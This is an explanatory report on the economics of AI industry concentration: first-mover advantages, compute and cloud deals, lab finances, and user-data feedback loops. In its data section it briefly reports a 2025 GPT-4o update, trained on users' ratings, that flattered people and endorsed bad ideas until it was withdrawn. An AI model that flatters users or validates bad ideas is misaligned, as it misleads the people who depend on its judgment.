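# Monopolistic advantages of early AI industry leaders and how they affect the pace of progress and safety

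## What a lasting lead means and who leads now

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Few companies do this. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest models on the market, Meta is close behind, and several Chinese companies trail by some months. These companies make foundation models, which are large, trained on broad data, and adaptable by the maker or its customers to many uses, from writing software to checking contracts. Training one takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them.

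How much the lead of so few companies matters depends on whether it lasts or rivals catch up within months, whether it changes the speed of AI progress compared with a market of many equal rivals, and whether it changes safety. A company well ahead has time to delay a risky release, which a company with a close rival may feel it lacks, but the leader also has fewer competitors to keep it in check.

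### Being first, being best and having market power

People who talk about an "AI monopoly" often confuse being first to market, having the best current model, and having market power. A company has market power if it can keep its prices well above its costs, or let quality slip, without losing its customers to competitors. A monopolist needs market power that rivals cannot erode, and a company can be first or best without having it.

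OpenAI's history shows that a company's lead in model quality can shrink while it keeps a large lead in users and revenue. In September 2023 the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra circulated a draft describing a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, 69% of spending on generative AI went to OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, whose AI products ran on OpenAI's models. Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised the draft, titled *Concentrating Intelligence*, a little over a year after circulating it. By then, 16 labs had models that users rated above the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's newest model was only narrowly the best, but the company still had far more users and revenue than anyone else. By November 2026 it seems to have lost its lead in revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, puts Anthropic's annualized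 revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Anthropic had ranked fourth on model quality in Korinek and Vipra's 2024 list.

Economists call the benefit of entering a market before others a first-mover advantage. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover advantages* (1988), the standard survey, traces this benefit to three sources: technological leadership, which comes from experience and from winning research races; early control of scarce inputs; and the costs buyers face if they switch to a later brand. The survey gives as much space to the advantages of entering late. A follower can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, and can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. It can also enter when the technology changes abruptly and the pioneer is slow to adapt out of habit.

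UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* recounts several of the main later studies, which cast doubt on the benefits of being first. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and been forgotten, so researchers had been counting successful followers as pioneers. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that being first lowered long-run profits on average. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon showed that researchers were much more likely to find a benefit if they measured success by market share, which a first entrant is bound to have at some point even if it never makes money.

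These are averages over industries that are mostly unlike AI, and Lieberman doubts that anyone can settle the general question. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla offer a narrower finding that is more useful here. In their models, pioneers did best where both the market and the technology changed slowly. A later study of European mobile operators is consistent with this, as the pioneers of 2G networks lost their edge in market share and profit when 3G arrived. AI technology changes very quickly, so an early start is weak evidence that OpenAI or any other company will stay ahead.

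### The leaders in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead most technical rankings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the top two models also lead Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues built a test of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rated it poor at software engineering.

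Ordinary users rank the models differently. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists the standings for 16 to 22 November. Google held the first three places, led by Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth at 1511, and Fable 5.2 was seventh at 1503. The votes reflect taste more than ability, and the gaps are small. A model rated Δ points higher than another should win a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). Gemini 4 Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2 gives it about a 53% chance of winning, an advantage few users would notice.

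The best followers include makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among these models, about three months behind the best closed models on one index. Amazon's Ergo leads the American open-weight models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu are the other notable Chinese developers, although none had a model in Arena's top 20 that week. All these rankings cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

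First place also changes hands often. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took the top of Epoch AI's index in June 2026, with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and that Anthropic had not led since 2024. OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-6 Astra, which came out around the start of September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. The top score rose by five points in about three months, while the gap between first and second was one or two points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

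The size and direction of a lead depend on the test. In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra five points below Fable 5.1. A claim that a company "leads AI" therefore needs a date and a measure. It is safer to say that two or three companies have alternated in the lead by small margins.

### Why costs push towards a few firms

The case for expecting monopoly, even with the leaders so close, rests on their costs. Korinek and Vipra divide these into a very large fixed cost for training the model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each area of use, and a low cost for each answer. A firm that sells more spreads its training cost over more answers, which economists call economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, find errors in code and plan a holiday, so a firm with one good general model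 need not pay for a new one in each industry.

Some invented figures make the effect plain. Suppose that training a model costs $5 billion and that each million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) costs $1 to serve. Average cost is then the training bill divided by the number of units sold, plus $1:

- A firm that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $5 billion / 10 billion + $1 = $1.50.
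- A firm that sells 2 billion units has an average cost of $5 billion / 2 billion + $1 = $3.50.

At a price of $2, the large firm makes $5 billion and the small one loses $3 billion, even if their models and engineers are equally good. Together the two firms spend $22 billion to supply 12 billion units. One firm could supply them all for $17 billion, because it would need only one training run. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, and water pipes are the usual example.

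The number of firms that can survive depends on the size of the market as well as the cost of training. At $2 a unit, a firm must sell 5 billion units to recover its $5 billion, so a market of 12 billion units has room for two firms. If the training cost triples and the market stays the same size, no firm can break even at that price. If the market triples too, it has room for two again. In Korinek and Vipra's view, the important question is whether the market grows faster than training costs. Rising costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, while rising capability enlarges the market. They did not think anyone could tell which would happen faster.

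The other danger they describe is market tipping, in which a small advantage grows until one firm holds most of the market. Many digital platform markets tipped in the 2000s. Many entrants lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others. Most eventually left the market, and the one or few firms that remained collected monopoly profits. Four forces drove this process: economies of scale and scope, network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join), feedback from user data, and users' reluctance to switch.

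Foundation models have economies of scale as large as those of platforms, but their network effects are much weaker, since a chatbot gets little better for one user when another signs up. Data from users helps, but it is not the main source of quality, and the economist Joshua Gans has shown that a lagging firm can even benefit from such learning if the value of extra data falls off quickly enough. Inertia still protects firms that already have customers. Korinek and Vipra add that a lab with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, an advantage platforms never had. They also worry about labs tying themselves to technology giants that control chips, data or distribution.

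### What weakens the inference to monopoly

Korinek and Vipra nonetheless described competition in November 2024 as fierce. Each of the top four labs had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. That would be close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. In the invented example, the price would fall to $1 and both firms would lose their entire $5 billion.

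Nobody can do that forever, so fierce competition now is poor evidence that the market won't become concentrated later. The platforms went through the same phase before weaker competitors dropped out. The product itself gives stronger reasons to doubt that the market will become concentrated.

Models differ in their strengths and prices. When Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its main index in October, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points but cost $10.04 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27. Several sellers can stay in business if buyers want different things. If the small firm in the example has a strength that its customers will pay $4 a unit for, it makes $1 billion a year despite its higher costs. This protection depends on the differences between models, and it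 would disappear if one model became both the best at everything and cheap.

A trained model also loses its value quickly. In September OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, two and a half times the price of its predecessor. Artificial Analysis found that by 17 November OpenAI was selling a better model for $40, and a smaller one that matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. If the large firm in the example had to retire its model after 5 billion units instead of 10 billion, its average cost would rise from $1.50 to $2, and it would make no profit at a $2 price. Open-weight models add to the pressure on profits. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear among investors that if free models stay good enough, buyers will choose models on price and the leading labs' margins will collapse.

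An entry barrier is a cost or obstacle that a newcomer must overcome and an established firm does not have to. A water company that has laid its pipes can use them for decades, while a challenger would have to lay a second set. But an AI company that paid to train last year's model has to pay to train this year's too, much as a newcomer does. The cost of training is therefore a barrier only to the extent that the established firm can raise the money more easily or needs to spend less.

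Retraining does not remove economies of scale, however. A firm that must spend $5 billion on every new model still needs enormous sales each time, so the market has room for only a few such firms. These costs alone would most likely produce a small group of firms that keep overtaking one another. To hold a lasting lead, one of them would need an advantage that outlasts any single model, such as cheaper chips, loyal customers, experienced staff, or the use of a strong model to help build its successor.

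## Compute: training costs, chips and cloud deals

Chips and data centres stay in use for years, while a model can lose its value in months, so an advantage in compute could outlast any single model. A lab with more chips than its rivals might build better models, or it might reserve so many chips that rivals can't get enough to compete.

### From chip designer to cloud owner

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, counts the chips of five designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia and AMD sell to companies that can pay and that US law allows them to supply. Google and Amazon designed their chips, the TPU and Trainium, for their own data centres, and outside labs mostly rent them. A lab that Nvidia turned away could use another company's chips, although it would have to adapt much of its software to them.

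There is much less choice of manufacturer. Apart from Huawei's, nearly all of these chips come from the factories of one company, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the chips.

Chip factories deal with designers, not labs, so a lab can do little at this stage to cut off a rival, but governments can do more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists the small number of suppliers as one reason governments can control compute. Another is that sellers can keep chips from a particular buyer, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms. The main example of such government control is US export controls on China. Nvidia and AMD complied by designing special chips for Chinese buyers, and Chinese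 developers also rely on Huawei.

Hyperscalers are the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta had no cloud business, so a lab looking to rent at the largest scale could choose from the other four, plus specialists such as CoreWeave.

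To get these figures, Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each designer has sold, then uses company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought them. It converts the chips into "H100 equivalents" by dividing each chip's rated top speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The exact percentage is uncertain because Epoch AI can't identify the owners of a significant minority of chips, leaves out chips smuggled into China, and relies on rated speed, which is only a rough guide to speed in use. But only very large errors would change the finding that a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute.

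### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each of five large American developers uses for research, training and serving customers. One of the five is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Rough share of world compute |
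|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, the world total of compute in operation according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total assumes that chips start work about three months after sale. If the delay is six months, the total falls to 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to about 15%. On either assumption, no lab used close to a majority of the world's compute. The five labs together used about 38% with a three-month delay and about half with a six-month delay. Smaller developers, open-weight models and systems such as those that choose advertisements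 used much of the rest.

The intervals are wide because labs seldom publish how many chips they use. OpenAI is the easiest case because it disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this figure into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling and the power each one needs. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud services, gives almost the same number.

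Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on compute that year. This could be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The figure has some support from Epoch AI, which estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held chips equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

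Google has the largest gap between the compute it owns and the compute its own AI lab uses. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company, but about half of its capacity went to its cloud business and part of the rest to search and advertising. Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, which owned almost none. Google can still decide what to do with its chips when a rental contract ends, a choice OpenAI does not have. Ownership matters more for controlling the future supply of compute than for giving a company's own lab an advantage today.

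### How cloud deals tie labs to their suppliers

Cloud companies have invested in AI labs as well as renting computing power to them. In April 2026, according to the investment site inter.capital, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon would get at least three dollars in future sales for every dollar it invests, and it also gains if its shares in Anthropic rise in value.

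In a January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of the labs' profits or revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received from a partner on that partner's cloud services.

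The staff worried that such deals could leave other developers short of compute and engineers, and make it expensive for a lab to change cloud providers. They also said a cloud company could learn its partner's technical and business secrets, which other competitors could not see. They did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

Anthropic has since described much the same risks from the customer's side, in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

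A cloud company's motives are mixed, though. If Amazon withheld chips from Anthropic, it might help its own models, but it would lose a huge customer and damage its investment in Anthropic. SpaceX, which has its own frontier lab, provides the clearest evidence that suppliers will serve their competitors. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, and part of a second one. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. By October, the two companies had signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

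Cloud deals have also become less exclusive since the FTC staff report. OpenAI, which once depended on Microsoft, now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, and has signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic spent years building software that moves its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it easier to leave any one supplier. It is also leasing data centres of its own through outside partners, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Few smaller labs could afford to build such software or lease their own data centres.

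A lab can lose its compute even when it is on good terms with its supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says either side can end the SpaceX agreement for the two Memphis sites with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX's own lab needed the chips, SpaceX could take them back, and Anthropic would have to find replacements within that time in a tight market. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that hyperscalers expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year and that this still would not meet demand. Epoch AI found that the hourly rental price of AI chips had risen by about 30% by May.

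Labs usually protect themselves against such a shortage with long contracts, which also create the biggest barrier to entry for newcomers. A lab founded in 2028 cannot rent a chip that Anthropic has reserved until 2035, however good its ideas. The strength of this barrier depends on the shortage, however. If cloud companies build more data centres than their customers need, newcomers will be able to rent cheaply while established labs are still paying the prices they agreed to during the boom.

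### What happens if revenue falls short

In early November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases, most of it for computing. That total excluded another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A week later the total was $900.9 billion, with half due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

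Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, but it may be able to get out of others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the commitments with conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion, which leaves about three-quarters of the total without them.

Anthropic is counting on revenue growth to pay the $70.7 billion it owes in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate, which would not cover those payments. By November, its revenue had reached a rate of $81 billion a year, which would leave about $10 billion for salaries and all other expenses. The payments then average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030.

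Anthropic has grown fast enough to make such a plan conceivable. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But compute costs have recently grown faster than sales. Anthropic took in about $2.07 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. In the third, it took in about $1.70, if You's slightly broader measure of spending is comparable.

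Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a lab has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much it can sell. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, that he expects it to beat about nine times in ten.

OpenAI bought compute more aggressively and later presented its larger supply to investors as an advantage over Anthropic. Kim agreed in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, arguing that Anthropic was likely to suffer for having underestimated demand. Anthropic's later purchases suggest that its managers came to a similar view.

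A hyperscaler with other businesses can survive a bad forecast more easily than an independent lab, because it can use spare chips for search or advertising, rent them out, or cover its losses from other profits. A lab with the same bills might have to sell itself. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant companies absorb their rivals. A lab that makes large commitments to keep its lead during a boom could therefore lose that lead to its suppliers in a slump.

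### Does the lab with the most compute win?

So far, the ranking of labs by compute has not matched their ranking by model quality. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic released the top-ranked model in June 2026. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, but its models were behind. SpaceX had enough spare compute to rent some to a competitor. These cases suggest that compute alone does not determine which lab has the best model, but they are few, the estimates are uncertain, and a lab's compute in December is an imperfect measure of what it used to build a model released in June.

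The reason becomes clearer when we count the compute for training a model, running experiments and serving customers separately. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, similarly said many of the models needed far less.

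The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. backslashN also relays a clarification from Anthropic that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. A count of the first stage alone would now miss a good deal of the compute. According to Epoch AI, this stage once accounted for 90–99% of training compute, but later stages have become much more important.

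A rough calculation shows how little 10^26 operations is for a frontier lab. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 simple operations a second on paper. Suppose it manages 30% of that in practice:

- The run takes 10^26 / (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 3,600), or about 47 million chip-hours.
- At $1.95 an hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, it costs about $91 million.
- Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the work in about 39 hours.

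The utilization rate is an assumption, and prices have risen, but the estimate's order of magnitude fits what little the labs have disclosed. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that training Claude Sonnet 3.7 took fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI. A $91 million run would be about 2% of the research and training budget. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, including failed ones, and on smaller models. Epoch AI similarly found that final training runs took a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The large fixed cost that pushes the industry towards a few firms is therefore mainly the cost of finding out how to train a good model.

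According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress from that research has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. "Algorithm" here means any part of the recipe for building a model, such as its design or the way it learns from data. To measure this progress, Epoch AI combines a trend in capabilities with data on training compute, and uses statistics to separate the effect of better software from that of more compute. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a method of this kind and estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 6 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in a year. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models more than the compute behind older ones, the true gain is larger.

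Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among those that took significant resources, the amount doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation very much, since some good ideas take little compute to test.

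Small tests can also mislead. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods barely help a small model but help a large one much more. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that could afford only the small test might drop the idea.

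How much faster does a lab with more compute make progress? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same researchers, a lab with twice the compute would progress about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45), though the exponents are guesses. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, and Anthropic about 60%, judging by its spending. OpenAI's lead in research compute was then only about 20%, which would make its progress 9% faster under this formula. Better researchers or a few good ideas could easily outweigh that.

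The gap between the leaders and smaller labs is far larger. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025. That would have paid for two runs of 10^26 operations at the price above, with nothing left for experiments. Anthropic was spending about 11 times as much, and the formula implies that it would progress about three times as fast with an equally good team. Z.ai could copy what others had discovered, but it would struggle to discover as much itself. Compute therefore seems to determine which labs can compete at the frontier more than which of them comes first.

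Labs also need compute to serve customers. Sales pay for research, so a lab that runs out of capacity loses income it could have spent on its next model. It can instead meet demand by taking chips from its researchers, but this can slow its research for a while.

Compute could become a more decisive advantage if the supply available to rent runs low. OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple case from Epoch AI, their joint share starts at 20%, and their compute grows fourfold each year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Well before then, they would have to slow down, outbid other users, or persuade chipmakers and cloud companies to build much faster, when the industry's investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A smaller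 lab without a long contract would have to bid against them for the remaining compute.

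## Data, customers and skilled staff

OpenAI has a record of what a billion people have asked ChatGPT and how they reacted to the answers. A rival with enough money can eventually buy chips, but it can buy this record only if OpenAI chooses to sell it. If the record makes the next model better, OpenAI's early start could give it a lasting advantage.

### The data feedback loop

The argument is that a company uses records of what people do with its product to improve it, and the better product attracts more users, who produce more records. This loop fails if the records don't show what went wrong, if they improve the product only slightly, or if customers don't care about the improvement.

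In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning that helps all customers from learning that helps only one. Google Maps uses traffic information from each driver to improve its predictions for all drivers, while a smart thermostat mostly learns the habits of one household. A chatbot company can learn in both ways. It can correct a faulty suggestion for everyone after thousands of programmers reject it, and its chatbot can remember that a particular user likes short answers, which helps only that user.

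A company can use customer data to improve its product for everyone, which makes the product more attractive to new customers. It can also learn about an individual customer, which gives that person a reason to stay but doesn't help the company win anyone else. Hagiu and Wright think a company is best protected when it has both kinds of learning.

### When the loop tips a market

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) presents a mathematical model of an established firm and an entrant that compete on price. In each period, one of them wins all the customers and learns from them. A firm will sell at a loss if the customers it gains will bring in enough profit later. The winner of the first period, which can be the entrant, improves its product and so wins every later period too.

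The entrant wins if its basic quality plus its learning value, L, is at least as high as the established firm's. For either firm,

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + …].

Here f(N) is what the firm's learning is worth to a customer after N periods of sales, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. L is a weighted average of what the firm's learning would be worth over time if the firm won all the customers from now on.

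Suppose the established firm has learned everything it can, and this is worth $10 to each customer. The entrant has learned nothing yet, but would reach $6 after one period and $10 after two. If δ is 0.9:

- The established firm's L is 10.
- The entrant's L is 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 6) + 0.81 × 10 = 8.64.

The entrant needs a basic product that is only $1.36 better, even though its rival's learning is worth $10 more today. It can make up the rest by charging low prices at first. If a better algorithm let it reach $14 instead of $10, its L would be 11.88, and it would win with the same basic product.

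This requires investors who will pay for the early losses, and a price that the entrant can cut. Hagiu and Wright point out that if the price is fixed at zero, customers choose whichever product is better today, so the entrant would need the full $10 advantage. Many people use chatbots for free, so an entrant can't win them over with a lower price, though it can offer them a stronger model or higher usage limits.

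The model in *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) leads to monopoly much more easily. Two firms compete by investing in quality, and user data makes each further improvement cheaper, so the firm with more users can match anything its rival does at lower cost. From almost any starting gap in quality, the smaller firm eventually gives up, and the leader then has little reason to keep improving its product either. Hiring the leader's engineers doesn't solve the smaller firm's problem, because the data stays with the leader.

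This result assumes that quality has no upper limit. With a limit, the leader would run out of improvements and the follower could catch up. Nobody has found a limit to the quality of AI models, so the assumption seems reasonable here. It is much less clear that user data is what makes a model cheap to improve. Anthropic had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's users when it took first place in Epoch AI's capability index in June 2026. If user data were decisive, OpenAI's lead should have been growing.

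The two pairs of economists also disagree about whether governments should make leaders share their data. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that sharing prevents tipping, because both firms then have the same costs. Hagiu and Wright find that sharing can hurt customers. An entrant that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to attract customers with low prices, so the leader can charge more until the data is shared.

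### How quickly extra data loses its value

A simple formula shows how a huge advantage in data can become a small advantage in quality. Suppose quality rises with the amount of data to the power 0.1:

- Ten times the data gives 10^0.1 = 1.26 times the quality, a gain of 26%.
- A hundred times the data gives a gain of 58%.
- Doubling the quality takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the data.

ChatGPT had about 4.5 times as many monthly users as Claude in the spring of 2026. If data grows in line with users, OpenAI's advantage under this formula would be 16%, which a rival could make up with a better training method. The exponent is invented, and the true one surely differs between tasks, but with any exponent well below 1, a large lead in data gives a much smaller advantage.

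A small gain in accuracy can still be worth a lot. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver assistance, where going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy can save lives. The same could be true of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. If a lab can find the rare errors only by watching millions of real tasks, the simple formula understates the advantage of the lab with the most users.

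### Whether the loop operates for current models

The coding tool Cursor is a clear example of the loop. In September 2025 its developers described repeatedly retraining the model that predicts a programmer's next edit, using fresh records of which suggestions people accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Cursor is close to an ideal case for the loop because users respond to each suggestion within seconds, and their response clearly shows whether it was useful.

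Reactions to a chatbot are harder to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the ratings had weakened other training signals that had kept flattery in check. More ratings of the same kind would not have fixed this, because people often like being flattered.

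Privacy terms also keep labs from using some of the most valuable data. OpenAI may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on data from business customers or from developers who connect their software to its models. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in August 2025, when it began asking consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. Companies pay for much of AI's most demanding work, so customer data improves models least on some of the tasks from which a lab could learn most.

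Rivals can also get data in other ways. *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), a review of the market for AI agents by the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, lists OpenAI's deals with Reddit and more than ten news publishers. Mistral, a much smaller French lab, has a deal with the news agency AFP. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the free-market think tank Mercatus Center, argues that open and commercial sources currently provide enough training data that access is not a barrier.

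Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, argues that owning a dataset is different from controlling the flow of new data. A lab that buys an archive gets only what has already been collected, while a company with users can keep collecting the data it needs. Google's search engine gives it a further advantage. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*, publishers can't opt out of Google's AI crawling without becoming harder to find in its search results. Google can therefore get for free some material that a new lab would have to license.

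Labs can also use models to generate training data, known as synthetic data. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek described training its model R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote solutions, and training reinforced the ones with correct answers. This stage of training used no worked examples from people, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

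To train agents for less tidy work, labs build or buy environments, such as imitation websites and offices, where an agent can practise and software can grade the results. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. A newcomer can buy from the same suppliers, but a lab with many customers has a better idea of which tasks to imitate.

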